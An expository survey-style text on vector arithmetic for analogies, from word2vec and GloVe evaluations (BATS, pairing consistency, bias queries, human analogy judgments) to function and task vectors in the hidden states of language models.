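Schluter points out that training places words with similar contexts together, so words for nationals form one cluster and words for languages another. This does not require *Dane* to have the same position relative to *Danish* as *Frenchman* has to *French*. Swapping the vectors of *Dane* and *Frenchman* would leave the average similarity within the cluster unchanged, but the analogies would fail. Schluter goes too far in concluding that parallel differences would arise only by chance, because matching ratios of co-occurrence are a reason to expect them. Still, clusters can form without parallel differences, so one has to test for the two separately.

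When two clusters are far apart, the differences between their members are nearly parallel no matter how the members are paired. For example, if two inputs are at (0, 0) and (0, 1) and their outputs are at (10, 0) and (10, 1), the true differences are both (10, 0), with a cosine similarity of 1. Matching each input with the wrong output gives (10, 1) and (10, −1), whose cosine similarity is still 0.98.

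Plots have the same weakness. Principal component analysis, a common way to draw high-dimensional vectors, finds the plane in which the points vary most. Schluter notes that applying it only to the words in the example pairs gives a plane that cuts through both clusters. The lines between the clusters then look roughly parallel even if the pairs do not match.

Fournier and colleagues therefore define two scores. One, the offset concentration score, is the average cosine similarity between all differences within one relation. It is 1 if they all point the same way and about 0 if their directions are unrelated.

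The pairing consistency score, on which Numberbatch did better than word2vec, compares the true pairs with wrong ones made from the same words:

1. Compute the cosine similarities between all true differences.
2. Shuffle the outputs so that no input keeps its own, and compute the same similarities for the shuffled pairs.
3. Find the probability that a randomly chosen similarity from step 1 is higher than one from step 2. This is the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well two groups of numbers separate.
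4. Repeat with 50 shuffles and average the results.

Chance is again 0.5. The table gives the results for word2vec, averaged over the ten relations of each type. The first three columns of numbers are offset concentration scores. For the third, Fournier and colleagues matched the inputs of one relation with the outputs of another of the same type.

| Type of relation | True pairs | Shuffled pairs | Outputs from another relation | Pairing consistency of true pairs |
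|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 0.295 | 0.111 | 0.147 | 0.85 |
| Word formation | 0.156 | 0.088 | 0.120 | 0.68 |
| World knowledge | 0.198 | 0.170 | 0.260 | 0.56 |
| Word meaning | 0.031 | 0.015 | 0.093 | 0.54 |

Inflections pass this test. Their true differences are clearly more parallel than those of shuffled pairs, and closeness between query and answer cannot explain this because the test involves no search. For world knowledge, most of the concentration comes from clusters. Shuffling the pairs hardly reduces it, and using outputs from the wrong relation increases it. Five other sets of word vectors showed a similar pattern. Pairing consistency ranged from 0.65 to 0.92 for inflections but never exceeded 0.55 for word meaning.

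Pairing consistency only measures whether true pairs rank above shuffled ones, so a high score does not mean that the differences are nearly parallel. Comparing each difference with the average of all of them can also overstate their agreement, because the average includes that difference. For n unrelated differences of equal length, the expected similarity to the average is about 1/√n, which is 0.14 for 50 pairs and 0.45 for five. Leaving each pair out of the average it is compared with avoids this problem.

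### Gender bias and the case for excluding the inputs

The exclusion rule also shaped some famous claims about bias. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues used analogies to demonstrate gender stereotypes in word vectors, most famously the one in the title of *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016). *Fair is Better than Sensational* (Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot, 2019) repeated several such queries with and without the rule, using word2vec vectors trained on Google News.

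| Query | Inputs excluded | Inputs allowed |
|---|---|---|
| *man* is to *doctor* as *woman* is to | *gynecologist* | *doctor* |
| *he* is to *doctor* as *she* is to | *nurse* | *doctor* |
| *man* is to *computer programmer* as *woman* is to | *homemaker* | *computer programmer* |

The unbiased answer to the second query is arguably *doctor*, which the rule excludes, so the answer *nurse* is poor evidence of bias. But the answers in the last column are not evidence that the vectors are unbiased, because with the inputs allowed, the search also completes "man is to king as woman is to" with *king*, and accuracy on the standard questions falls from 74% to 21%. Nissim and colleagues argue that analogies are the wrong tool for measuring human biases in word vectors, though they do not dispute that the vectors contain them.

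Other choices affected the published examples too. Bolukbasi and colleagues used their own formula, which looks for nearby words whose difference is parallel to a given one, and kept only the 50,000 most common words. With that vocabulary, the formula returns *midwife* for *man*, *doctor* and *woman*. With 100,000 words, it returns *gynecologist*, the 51,839th most common word.

Selective reporting can be even more misleading. Nissim and colleagues describe a 2019 paper by Thomas Manzini and colleagues that reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". The researchers had accidentally reversed the query, so they had found the opposite analogy. They had picked the answer from a list of top candidates, and such a list can support either conclusion.

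There are nevertheless good reasons to exclude the inputs. Analogies traditionally have four different terms, as do the standard test questions. Linzen grants that a person who understood the task would probably rule out the three given words. For someone who wants the plural of *cat*, the answer *cat* is useless. The right answer also often ranks just below the inputs. For inflections, Rogers and colleagues found that allowing the inputs cut accuracy from 59.5% to 10.5%, but the right word was still among the top three candidates 72.2% of the time, compared with 79.5% when they excluded the inputs.

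Excluding the inputs as possible answers fails when an input is the right answer. The past tense of *split* is *split*, and *snow* is to *white* as *sugar* is to *white*. BATS contains many questions of the second kind. They may explain why word2vec's accuracy on world knowledge stayed at about 20% when Fournier and colleagues allowed the inputs, since gains on these questions would offset losses on others.

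Excluding the inputs from the search is sensible when the goal is to find answers, because it uses what one knows about the task. But as Linzen points out, building this rule into the search makes success weaker evidence about the geometry of the space. Anyone making a claim about the geometry should report accuracy with and without the exclusion.

### A protocol for any domain

The following controls apply to words, images, puzzle grids and anything else a network can encode. Each checks for a different way of getting good results without a vector that represents the rule.

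| Control | What to do | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Query-only baseline | Search from the query's vector, with the same exclusions | The answer was just the query's neighbor |
| Zero vector | Run the whole procedure with v = 0, including any rescaling and the decoder | The readout caused the change |
| Another rule's vector | Add an equally long vector computed from a different rule | Any shift of that size would have worked |
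| Shuffled pairs | Match each example input with the wrong output | The vector only points from one cluster to another |
| Reversed direction | Subtract the vector, and also ask the questions backwards | The answers have few competitors nearby |
| Untrained encoder | Use the same network with random weights | The regularity was already in the raw inputs |
| Change-only score | Give no credit for content that the rule leaves alone | Copying the query earned the score |

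In a plain search, testing with a zero vector adds little information beyond the query-only baseline. The test is more useful with a decoder, where it produces a reconstruction of the query. Any difference between the reconstruction and the original is due to encoder or decoder error, not the transformation vector.

A vector from another rule needs to have the same length as the one under test, because a much longer vector can push the query out of its neighborhood and make the control too easy to beat. In *Emergent morpho-phonological representations in self-supervised speech models*, Gauthier, Breiss and colleagues (2025) tested spoken-word vectors from Wav2Vec2, a network trained on unlabeled speech, and from a projection of its vectors that they had trained to tell words apart. They added, for example, the difference between *shirt* and *shirts* to *cheese*, and ranked 334,008 recorded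 words by similarity to the result. With the projection, the right plural had an average rank of about 1, where 0 is best. With differences between random words, the average rank of the right answer was 94,306. But two random words probably differ much more than a singular and its plural, so this gap does not show how well the right answer would have ranked just because it was close to the query.

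The tests with other rules are more informative. Vectors from noun plurals worked on verbs, such as *own* and *owns*, and using the wrong word class worsened the rank by only 7.1 places on average. The vectors even transferred to pairs like *though* and *those*, where the second word is not an inflection of the first. Given *bays* and *base* as possible partners for *bay*, they strongly favored *bays*, which follows the usual sound pattern of English endings. So the vector represents this sound pattern rather than the grammatical plural. Without these tests, the high accuracy on nouns would have looked like evidence for a plural vector.

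Shuffling which output is paired with which input has no effect on a vector averaged over all the example pairs, because it changes neither the mean input nor the mean output. To test an averaged vector, one can compute the pairing consistency of the individual differences and also check whether adding the vector produces the right member of the output group, for instance Paris rather than just some capital.

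Reversal can refer to two tests. The first subtracts the vector instead of adding it, which should make the method fail, but Linzen still found 45% accuracy on plurals. The second asks the questions backwards, which should give similar accuracy if the rule is one-to-one. A large gap in accuracy between the two directions means that the neighborhoods around the encoded items are affecting the result.

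The untrained-encoder control matters most for images and grids. If a rule brightens every pixel by the same amount, the difference between output and input is the same for every picture before any encoding. A linear encoder with random weights preserves this, so it yields a constant transformation vector without any training. For words, the control is usually too easy to beat, because an untrained network that assigns each word its own random vector contains no information about how words are related.

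Finally, the score should measure the change. If a rule recolors 5 cells of a 100-cell grid, returning the query unchanged gets 95% of the cells right. A better score is

1 − (errors in the prediction) / (errors made by copying the query)

Copying the query then scores 0 and a perfect answer scores 1. A prediction with two wrong cells scores 0.6, although 98% of its cells are right. A prediction that recolors all five cells correctly but gets ten others wrong scores −1, because it is farther from the right answer than the unchanged query.

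## Word relations and human analogies

How well the arithmetic works on words depends mostly on the relation. It often finds plurals and capitals but rarely finds synonyms or the parts of things. Researchers can also use people's completions and ratings of analogies to test whether the parallelogram rule describes human answers as well as dictionary ones.

### The 2013 test

Mikolov and colleagues took their vectors from a recurrent network they had trained to predict the next word in 320 million words of broadcast news. The network has one list of weights for each word in its vocabulary, and these lists served as the word vectors. The training data had no labels for grammar or meaning.

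The test used 100 common words from each of four groups (comparative adjectives, plural nouns, possessive nouns and base forms of verbs), with each word matched to five others from its group. This gave 8,000 questions such as "see is to saw as return is to what", with each pair appearing in both directions. The comparison method, latent semantic analysis (LSA), used the same news text. LSA is an older method that compresses counts of how often each word occurs in each document.

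| Vectors | Adjectives | Nouns | Verbs | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSA, 320 dimensions | 11.3% | 18.1% | 20.7% | 16.5% |
| Network, 80 dimensions | 9.3% | 5.2% | 30.4% | 16.2% |
| Network, 640 dimensions | 21.0% | 25.2% | 54.8% | 34.7% |
| Several networks combined, 1,600 dimensions | 23.9% | 29.2% | 62.2% | 39.6% |

The network solved 39.6% of the analogies, far more than guessing from a vocabulary of 82,000 words would, even though it had not been trained on any analogies. It was more than twice as accurate on verbs as on adjectives.

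The vectors were also tested on meaning, using the competition dataset SemEval-2012 Task 2. It contains 79 narrow relations, each with three or four model pairs such as *clothing* and *shirt*, and the task is to rank further pairs by how well they fit. The best vectors reached an average rank correlation of 0.275 with human rankings, against 0.230 for the best earlier system. Both words of each pair were given, so no search was necessary. A pair c, d was scored against a model pair a, b by the cosine between c + b − a and d. This score rises when c and d are similar, so part of the correlation may come from pairs whose words are close together.

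### A broader set of relations

A larger test that Mikolov's group also published in 2013 made the method look much better than it is on most relations, because more than half of the test's questions about meaning (56.7%) concern countries and their capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016) introduced BATS in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings* to correct this imbalance. Its 40 relations are divided equally among four types, and the word pairs combine into 99,200 questions. For the grammatical relations, they left out words that a dictionary database lists under more than one part of speech, such as *walk*. For the other relations, they accepted several answers to some questions, such as both *mammal* and *canine* for *dog*.

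The same GloVe vectors had an accuracy of 80.4% on the older test and 28.5% on BATS. The next table gives the average for each type from a later run by Drozd and colleagues, also with GloVe. The last two columns show the spread within each type, which Gladkova and colleagues measured with vectors from a factorized PMI matrix.

| Type of relation | GloVe average | Among the easiest | Among the hardest |
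|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 59.9% | *student*, *students* (71%) | *following*, *follows* (20%) |
| World knowledge | 31.5% | *Athens*, *Greece* (77%) | *fox*, *den* (0%) |
| Word meaning | 10.9% | *up*, *down* (33%) | *player*, *team* (0%) |
| Word formation | 10.2% | *create*, *recreate* (24%) | *life*, *lifeless* (0%) |

A typical wrong answer to a question about meaning was another form of one of the input words. For "cherry is to red as potato is to what", the search returned *potatoes* instead of *brown*. Gladkova and colleagues therefore suggest excluding such forms along with the inputs. The error also shows that the transformation vector contributed little, because one would expect *potatoes* from the query alone.

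Some failures depend on the vectors rather than the relation. The relation between a famous person and a nationality (*Lincoln*, *American*) scored 19% with a context window of two words on either side, but 3% with four. Scores for 19 of the 40 relations were still improving or level at 1,200 dimensions, while 14 peaked between 200 and 1,100. Gladkova and colleagues suggest that once a vector covers the core of a relation, further dimensions add noise, as the later eigenvector analyses also found. No single setting was best for every relation, so anyone who needs a particular one should tune the vectors for it.

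### Classifying the differences

A search returns one word and reveals little about the difference vector itself. In *Take and Took, Gaggle and Goose, Book and Read*, Vylomova, Rimell and colleagues (2015) asked whether the difference vector alone is enough to identify a relation. They collected 12,458 word pairs covering 15 relations and subtracted the input vector from the output vector for each pair.

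A program first grouped the differences without being given the relations. With word2vec vectors, about 90% of the pairs like *accept* and *accepts* were in one cluster. Many of the exceptions, such as *study* and *studies*, can be either nouns or verbs. The pairs of wholes and parts split by topic, with separate clusters for weapons, dwellings and vehicles. Pairs like *army* and *ants* were in a mixed cluster where the second word was usually an animal, so the animal affected the difference more than the relation did.

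They then trained classifiers on nine of the relations. When every test pair belonged to one of the nine, a linear classifier reached an average F-score of 0.97. The F-score combines precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, with recall, the share of correct pairs that the classifier accepts. This looks like near-perfect recognition, but a linear classifier scores a pair by

θ · (b − a) = θ · b − θ · a

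where θ is its list of weights. Each word contributes its own number, and nothing in the formula depends on whether the two words belong together. If one shuffles the outputs among the pairs of a relation, the average score stays exactly the same. The classifier can therefore succeed by learning what kinds of words a relation takes, such as a present-tense verb followed by a past-tense one.

Vylomova and colleagues made the task harder by adding an equal number of random word pairs to the test, and they used classifiers that allow curved boundaries. The classifiers wrongly accepted *turn* and *took* as the present and past tense of the same verb. For wholes and parts, only 13% of the accepted pairs were correct. To remedy this, they added reversed and shuffled pairs to the training data as examples of wrong pairs.

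| Relation | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *know*, *knew* | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| *animal*, *dog* | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| *airplane*, *cockpit* | 0.13 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.84 |
| *army*, *ants* | 0.43 | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| *vote*, *revote* | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

The results for the past tense hardly changed, which suggests that its differences were already distinctive. For collective nouns, the classifier lost almost half of its correct answers once it could no longer accept a pair just because it ended in an animal.

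Even the improved figures may be too high for some relations, because a classifier that has seen *animal* with *cat* and *pig* can learn to accept any pair that starts with *animal*. When Vylomova and colleagues used different words for training and testing, the classifiers trained with wrong pairs stayed precise but found far fewer of the correct pairs.

### Why the type of relation matters

Of the relations between words, inflection comes closest to meeting the condition for vector arithmetic to work. *Students* appears more often with *these* and *are*, and less often with *a* and *is*, than *student* does. *Wives* differs from *wife* in much the same way, so the two pairs have roughly the same co-occurrence ratios across the whole vocabulary.

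Prefixes and suffixes look just as regular in writing, but they change meaning by different amounts. Vylomova and colleagues cite *union*, which mostly appears in texts about labor, and *reunion*, which appears in texts about social gatherings, so the difference between the two words contains far more than "again". Rarity may explain some of the failures, such as those with *lifeless* and *overused*, but it can't explain all of them. Pairs like *provide* and *provider* scored 2% and pairs like *actor* and *actress* scored 25%, although the words are about equally common.

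For synonyms, there is hardly anything to transfer. Vylomova and colleagues left them out because they only wanted relations with a fixed direction, and synonymy holds both ways. They also left out word similarity because it has no uniform content that a difference vector could represent, except that the difference should be short. Both reasons agree with the exact condition, under which the vector of a symmetric relation must be zero. With a zero vector, the method reduces to the query-only baseline, so if it finds *couch* from *sofa*, the likely reason is that the two words are already close. The same is probably true of *up* and *down*, since the true pairs of such relations differ little from shuffled ones. Part-whole relations do have content, but it varies with the topic, as the separate clusters for weapons and vehicles show.

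World-knowledge relations differ in how regularly they appear in text. News reports mention Athens and Greece in much the same ways as Paris and France, but there is no comparable pattern for a fox and its den. Several of these relations also map many inputs to one output. For example, Bolivia and Peru both map to Spanish.

An encoder that reads spelling avoids most of the difficulty with grammatical analogies. The survey by Petersen and colleagues describes a 2022 system that reads each word letter by letter, applies the vector arithmetic and spells out the answer with a decoder. It was almost perfect on grammatical analogies in eight languages, and it can produce words that are in no vocabulary. Analogies of meaning seem to require a different approach. In two studies that the survey covers, training language models on BATS made them worse at test sets that contain only analogies of meaning.

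### How people complete analogies

A dictionary or an encyclopedia can settle the answers in BATS, but not the answers to many other analogies. Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020), in *Parallelograms revisited*, therefore collected people's answers. In three experiments, 486 people completed more than 800 problems such as "wrench is to toolbox as goldfish is to what", with about 30 answers per problem. People often disagreed, and the most popular answer accounted for roughly half of the responses on average.

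They compared three rules, each of which ranks every word in the vocabulary:

- The parallelogram rule ranks words by their similarity to c + b − a.
- The similarity rule ranks them by their similarity to c, which is the query-only baseline.
- The nearest-neighbor rule, which two psychologists proposed in 1993, checks whether a is closer to b or to c. If a is closer to b, the answer should be near c, and otherwise it should be near b.

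The similarity rule best described the full range of human answers. When the two rules ranked an answer differently, the similarity rule ranked it higher than the parallelogram rule did in 57% of cases with GloVe vectors and 54% with word2vec. These margins are small, but surprising for a rule that ignores the example pair. For the most popular answer to each problem, the parallelogram rule did slightly better, though the difference could be due to chance.

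People in a hurry might choose a related word without thinking about the relation. To rule this out, Peterson and colleagues showed another group two complete pairs at a time and asked them to rate how similar the relationships were on a scale from 1 to 7. The cosine between the two pairs' vector differences predicted these ratings best for relations like that between *farmer* and *tractor*. It did not predict them at all for similar words (*car*, *auto*), opposites (*old*, *young*) or things paired with a quality they lack (*harmony*, *discordant*). Similar words and opposites are also among the relations one would expect to have no constant vector.

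Two further experiments tested for judgments that no fixed set of difference vectors could reproduce. People's ratings sometimes depended on the order of the word pairs, whereas the cosine between two vectors is the same in either order. People who saw *angry* and *smile* before *exhausted* and *run* gave an average rating of 4.76, while those who saw the pairs in the opposite order gave an average of 2.36. Ratings differed significantly between the two orders in 75 of 500 such comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

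The other experiment tested the triangle inequality, which implies that two points close to a third cannot be far from each other. People rated the analogy "*nurse* is to *patient* as *mother* is to *baby*" 5.55 out of 7, and "*mother* is to *baby* as *frog* is to *tadpole*" 6.35. If similarity falls exponentially with distance, which is a standard law in psychology, "*nurse* is to *patient* as *frog* is to *tadpole*" should be rated at least 5.1, but people rated it 2.45. Nine of the twelve triples in the experiment clearly violated the inequality.

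Both problems seem to arise because a pair has several relations. A mother cares for a baby and is also its parent, and the other pair in the analogy determines which relation comes to mind. A single difference vector has to represent both at once. Peterson and colleagues note that context-dependent vectors might avoid the problem.

### The reply from 2026

Liu and colleagues, including Griffiths, also defended the parallelogram rule. They suspected that the rule had failed because people are poor at producing analogies, so they used language models to produce better ones. They gave 846 of the earlier problems to six models: GPT-5-mini, o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1, two sizes of Qwen3 and Gemma-3-27B. Each model answered every problem 40 times, in four wordings. The researchers then recruited 390 people to rate 4,048 completed analogies from the SemEval part of the problems on a scale of 1 to 7.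 They excluded answers that only one person or model had given.

Five of the six models received slightly higher average ratings than people, with leads ranging from 0.08 points for Gemma to 0.18 for GPT-5-mini. The smaller Qwen3 model was level with people. Some model answers were clearly better than the human ones. For "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to what", the models' answer, *shock*, was rated 6.38, while the best human answer, *chaos*, was rated 5.62.

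The models' answers also fitted the parallelogram better than people's did. The parallelogram rule ranked 86% of the models' answers in the top 0.1% of a GloVe vocabulary of 2.2 million words, against 78% of the human answers. The similarity rule did better for both groups, with 89% and 84%, but it did not explain why some answers were better than others. The models' advantage in the ratings was larger on problems where their answers were closer to a parallelogram than people's (a standardized coefficient of about 0.2). It was slightly smaller where their answers were more similar to the third term. Rarer words also received better ratings, an effect about as strong as the parallelogram's.

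The models did better than people mostly because people gave more weak answers. When Liu and colleagues compared only the most common human answer with the most common answer from each model, no model did better than people, and two did slightly worse. The most common answers made up 85% of the models' responses but 64% of the human ones, so people gave more unusual answers, which were often poor. The sampling settings contributed to this difference by excluding the least likely words for the four open models. Even when only the most common human and model answers were compared, the one closer to forming a parallelogram tended to be rated higher.

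Liu and colleagues then adjusted the GloVe vectors. They built 123,454 analogies from 4,422 word pairs and trained a single transformation of all the word vectors to bring c + b − a closer to d. No pair from the test was in the training data. With the adjusted vectors, the rule's top answer matched 9.8% of human answers, up from 4.8%, and 13.0% of the models' answers, up from 6.3%. The correlation between an answer's rating and its closeness to the computed vector rose from 0.16 to 0.24.

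Liu and colleagues consider this the strongest evidence that the ratings depend on the geometry of relations, but it is weaker than it looks. The training pairs were sorted by the same classification of relations from which the SemEval problems come, so the adjustment gave the vectors information about the relations in the test. Almost any method that used this information would be expected to predict the ratings better. A correlation of 0.24 also leaves about 94% of the variation in ratings unexplained.

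### Producing an analogy and judging one

The parallelogram rule could describe how people come up with an answer or which answers they consider good. The two studies conflict much less if one separates these readings.

The parallelogram rule describes poorly how people produce answers, since similarity to the third term predicts the full range of responses better. However, the averages exaggerate the gap. In the 2026 data, the parallelogram rule placed 1% of human answers so far down its list that they accounted for half of its average rank. Its top few dozen candidates included more human answers than the similarity rule's did.

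Haste cannot fully explain why similarity best described people's answers, because similarity also best described the answers of the language models, which were under no time pressure. Liu and colleagues suggest more simply that a good answer usually resembles the third term (*queen* and *king* are both royal), so a similar word is a reasonable fallback when the relation is unclear.

The rule has better support as an account of how people judge analogies. Rumelhart and Abrahamson's students, too, ranked answers they were given. Older research is consistent with this. According to the survey by Petersen and colleagues, people tend to remember comparisons that look alike on the surface but prefer those that share a relation. Still, the link between the rule and people's ratings is weak, and it is missing for opposites and synonyms. The rule also cannot account for ratings that change with the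 order of the pairs. The ratings also have biases. For "diary is to person as biography is to what", raters preferred *author* to *subject*, though either is defensible, apparently because a person writing a diary comes to mind first.

Neither reading explains how a language model finds its answer. Liu and colleagues tested internal vectors from every fourth layer of the four open models, and these predicted human ratings less well than GloVe did. The vectors of words within a complete analogy did even worse than those of single words. These results give little support to the idea of parallelograms inside the models, but the test only compares the models' vectors with people's ratings. A model could still add a vector for the relation at some step of its computation. Testing this would require changing the model's hidden states and checking whether its answer changes.

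## Analogies in the hidden states of language models

Researchers have to read and change a language model's hidden states to find out whether it reaches its answers by adding a vector. This requires access to the model's weights, so they use open models, many of them several years old.

### What a hidden state contains

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a vector. This vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7b), each of which adds something to it. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the hidden state after layer ℓ as

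h(ℓ) = h(ℓ − 1) + m(ℓ) + a₁(ℓ) + … + a_J(ℓ)

Each a is the output of an attention head, a component that brings in information from earlier tokens. The term m is the output of a feedforward network, which processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model compares the state of the final token with the output vector of each token in its vocabulary and turns the results into probabilities for the next token.

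For analogies, f(x) is usually the hidden state of a word's last token at some chosen layer. This hidden state contains much more than the word's meaning. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025) give the example of *boat* in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*. The word means a vehicle that floats, but it is also a lowercase, singular English noun that starts with *b* and rhymes with *coat*.

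To see why this makes subtraction noisy, suppose that each state is the sum of a meaning part m(w) and a spelling part s(w). Then f(Athens) − f(Greece) + f(China) is

[m(Athens) − m(Greece) + m(China)] + [s(Athens) − s(Greece) + s(China)]

The first bracket may be close to m(Beijing), but the second combines three spellings unrelated to that of *Beijing*. If the spelling parts are unrelated and each has squared length σ², the expected squared distance between the second bracket and s(Beijing) is 4σ², twice the expected squared distance between the spelling parts of two random words.

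Shared context is easier to handle. If the same words precede every item and add about the same vector to each state, the sum contains that vector once, just as the state for *Beijing* does. The unchanged tokens in Zhang and McCoy's sequences cancel for the same reason.

### Arithmetic on word meanings and spellings

Feucht and colleagues reduced the interference with the help of attention heads that copy words from earlier in a text. Some of these, the concept induction heads, copy a word's meaning. Others, the token induction heads, copy its exact tokens. A head's weights include a fixed matrix that determines what it extracts from a hidden state, so the matrices of the concept heads should pick out meaning. The procedure for Llama-2-7b was:

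1. Add up the matrices of the 80 strongest concept induction heads to get a single matrix L.
2. Run every word through the model after a fixed phrase, such as "She travelled to", and save the hidden state of its last token at one layer.
3. Multiply each state by L and compute L f(Athens) − L f(Greece) + L f(China).
4. Search for the nearest neighbor among all the words in the task, after multiplying their states by L too.

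This raised nearest-neighbor accuracy from 47% with the raw states to 80%. For capital cities, the arithmetic was as accurate as the model was with five solved examples in its prompt.

The search did not exclude the input words, and when it failed, the nearest neighbor was often one of them. The query-only baseline would therefore always return the query and score zero, so closeness to the query can't explain the result by itself. But the candidates were only the words in the task. In a pool of countries and capitals, a vector that points roughly from countries to capitals may be enough if Beijing is the capital closest to China. A pairing consistency score would show how much information the differences contain beyond that general direction.

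Concept heads did better on capitals and family words, while token heads did better on changes of spelling, such as *code* to *coding*. Both worked for plural nouns, but only token heads worked for verb pairs like *search* and *searches*, perhaps because this ending marks grammatical agreement and hardly affects meaning. Selecting heads was usually more accurate than adding up the matrices of all the model's heads, but it gave no advantage for adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

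Opposites such as *possible* and *impossible* failed, as the exact condition predicts for a rule that returns to the original word when applied repeatedly. Many-to-one tasks also tended to fail, as did matching national parks with their states. Accuracy was lower for present participles than for capitals, although participles look simpler, and Feucht and colleagues could not explain why.

Without a phrase, accuracy on currencies fell sharply, probably because a word like *real* is not recognizable as money on its own. Accuracy on common capitals rose slightly.

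The information needed for the arithmetic takes up only a small part of the hidden state. Feucht and colleagues reduced L to its 256 strongest directions out of 4,096, and accuracy did not drop. This supports their explanation that the rest of the state mostly interferes.

### A vector that the model adds itself

The researchers do the arithmetic in these experiments, but Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, found evidence that a model can do something similar on its own. They asked GPT2-Medium, which has 24 layers, about the capital of Poland and converted the hidden state into next-token probabilities after every layer. The most likely token was *Poland* in the middle layers and *Warsaw* from layer 19 onward.

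The feedforward network at that layer caused the switch. Its output is the difference between the hidden state after the update and the one before, so adding it changes a state that stands for *Poland* into one that stands for *Warsaw*. Unlike an ordinary transformation vector, this output is a change within one token's state and does not require encoding the two words separately.

To test whether the same vector works for other countries, Merullo and colleagues replaced the feedforward outputs of layers 18 to 23 with it while the model processed strings such as "table mug free China table mug free China table mug free". This string leads the model to predict *China* next but contains no hint about capitals. They did the same for uppercasing and the past tense.

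| Task | Right answer became the top token | Common error: no real effect |
|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 21.3% | about 37% |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 53.5% | about 4% |
| Present to past tense | 7.8% | about 19% |

The correct capital rose from about 10th place to 3rd on average, so adding the vector often improved the right answer's rank without making it the model's top prediction. Because the comparison was with the unmodified model, it does not separate the effect of adding the vector from the effect of removing the layers' own outputs.

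A reversal test gives better evidence for uppercasing. On a task that required changing *brown* to *Brown*, the intact model was right 41% of the time. Removing the top third of the model's feedforward networks lowered accuracy to 4.5%, and putting the uppercasing vector in place of their outputs raised it to 29.5%. Subtracting the vector instead brought accuracy to zero and, in other contexts, turned capitals into lowercase letters.

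Merullo and colleagues looked for this mechanism in nine tasks and found it only for one-to-one relations. It also seems specific to answers the model has to recall or construct. When the answer was already in the prompt, the models could copy it and needed the feedforward networks much less. Removing 24 of these networks from BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, reduced accuracy by 17% on the copying version of the color task but by 73% when the model had to capitalize the answer. In GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, only the uppercasing vector worked well, so some details differ between models.

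### Task vectors and function vectors

A language model can learn a rule from examples in its prompt. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", it is likely to answer *Yellow*. Two groups found in 2023 that a single vector can capture much of what the model learns from such examples, but neither computed the vector by subtracting encoded inputs from encoded outputs.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, saved the hidden state of the final arrow in a prompt of examples, at a middle layer. They ended the prompt with a dummy query, such as *Plum*, so that the state would not contain the real one. Then they ran the model on only the real query and an arrow, and replaced the arrow's state at the same layer with the saved one. Across 18 tasks and several models, this kept 80% to 90% of the accuracy the models reached with the examples in the prompt.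 Without the examples or the saved state, they reached only 10% to 20%.

The inserted vector can override examples in the prompt. When the examples showed the past tense but the vector came from a task with *-ing* forms, the model produced the *-ing* form 95% of the time. All the tasks were simple and had single-token answers, and Hendel and colleagues did not explain how the model builds or uses the vector.

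Todd and colleagues built their function vector from attention heads. They scrambled the outputs in the example prompts so that no rule connected them with the inputs. While the model processed these scrambled prompts, they inserted one head's average output from intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs of the heads with the largest effects, 10 out of 448 in GPT-J.

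Adding a vector built from selected attention heads to a hidden state about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5%, with no examples in the prompt. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. Both results cover only queries that the model answered correctly when given ten examples in the prompt. Adding the average hidden state instead gave 9.5% accuracy in GPT-J, so selecting the heads made a large difference.

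| Vector | Where it comes from | How it is used | Output minus input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word difference (Feucht and colleagues) | States of two words, multiplied by L | Added to the query | Yes |
| Feedforward update (Merullo and colleagues) | One layer's change to a state | Inserted in place of later updates | Only within one token's state |
| Task vector (Hendel and colleagues) | State of the arrow after several examples | Replaces the arrow's state | No |
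| Function vector (Todd and colleagues) | Average outputs of selected heads | Added to the last token's state | No |

The distinction matters for opposites, which no constant difference can represent. The function vector for opposites was still right 48.2% of the time in GPT-J. This is possible because the layers after the addition process the sum further, as a decoder does. The vector can then select the operation these layers perform, like the name of a function in a computer program.

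Todd and colleagues give two further reasons for this interpretation. Function vectors work in the early and middle layers but have almost no effect in the last layers, where a simple shift toward the answer should still work. Merullo and colleagues' vectors, by contrast, work best in later layers.

The other reason is that a function vector does more than favor likely answers. The vector for capitals, when converted directly into token probabilities, favors names such as Moscow, Bangkok and Paris. But a second vector, built to favor the same tokens by nearly the same amounts, reached only 29.0% accuracy, compared with 83.2% for the original. The evidence is weaker for opposites, where the second vector reached 39.6%.

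One can also do parallelogram arithmetic on the functions themselves. Take the task of naming the capital of the last country in a list. Todd and colleagues computed a vector for it as

last capital = last item + first capital − first item

where each term is the function vector for one task. The result was right 60% of the time in GPT-J. The function vector extracted from examples of the task itself managed 15%, and the model with ten examples in its prompt 32%. But for translating the last word into French, the computed vector scored 6% and the extracted one 16%. Picking an item and transforming it may be separate operations for some tasks, but this does not hold in general.

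### How far function vectors transfer

Todd and colleagues also tested function vectors on 20 other prompt templates, which differed in details such as the symbol between input and output. With the vector added and no examples in the prompt, accuracy averaged 40.0%, compared with 6.2% for the model alone. Larger changes of format, however, can produce very different vectors. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted function vectors for seven relations from four Llama and Qwen models with 7 to 72 billion parameters, using open-ended English prompts, open-ended prompts in another language, and multiple-choice prompts. For the same relation, the vectors from open-ended prompts were nearly at right angles to those from multiple-choice prompts.

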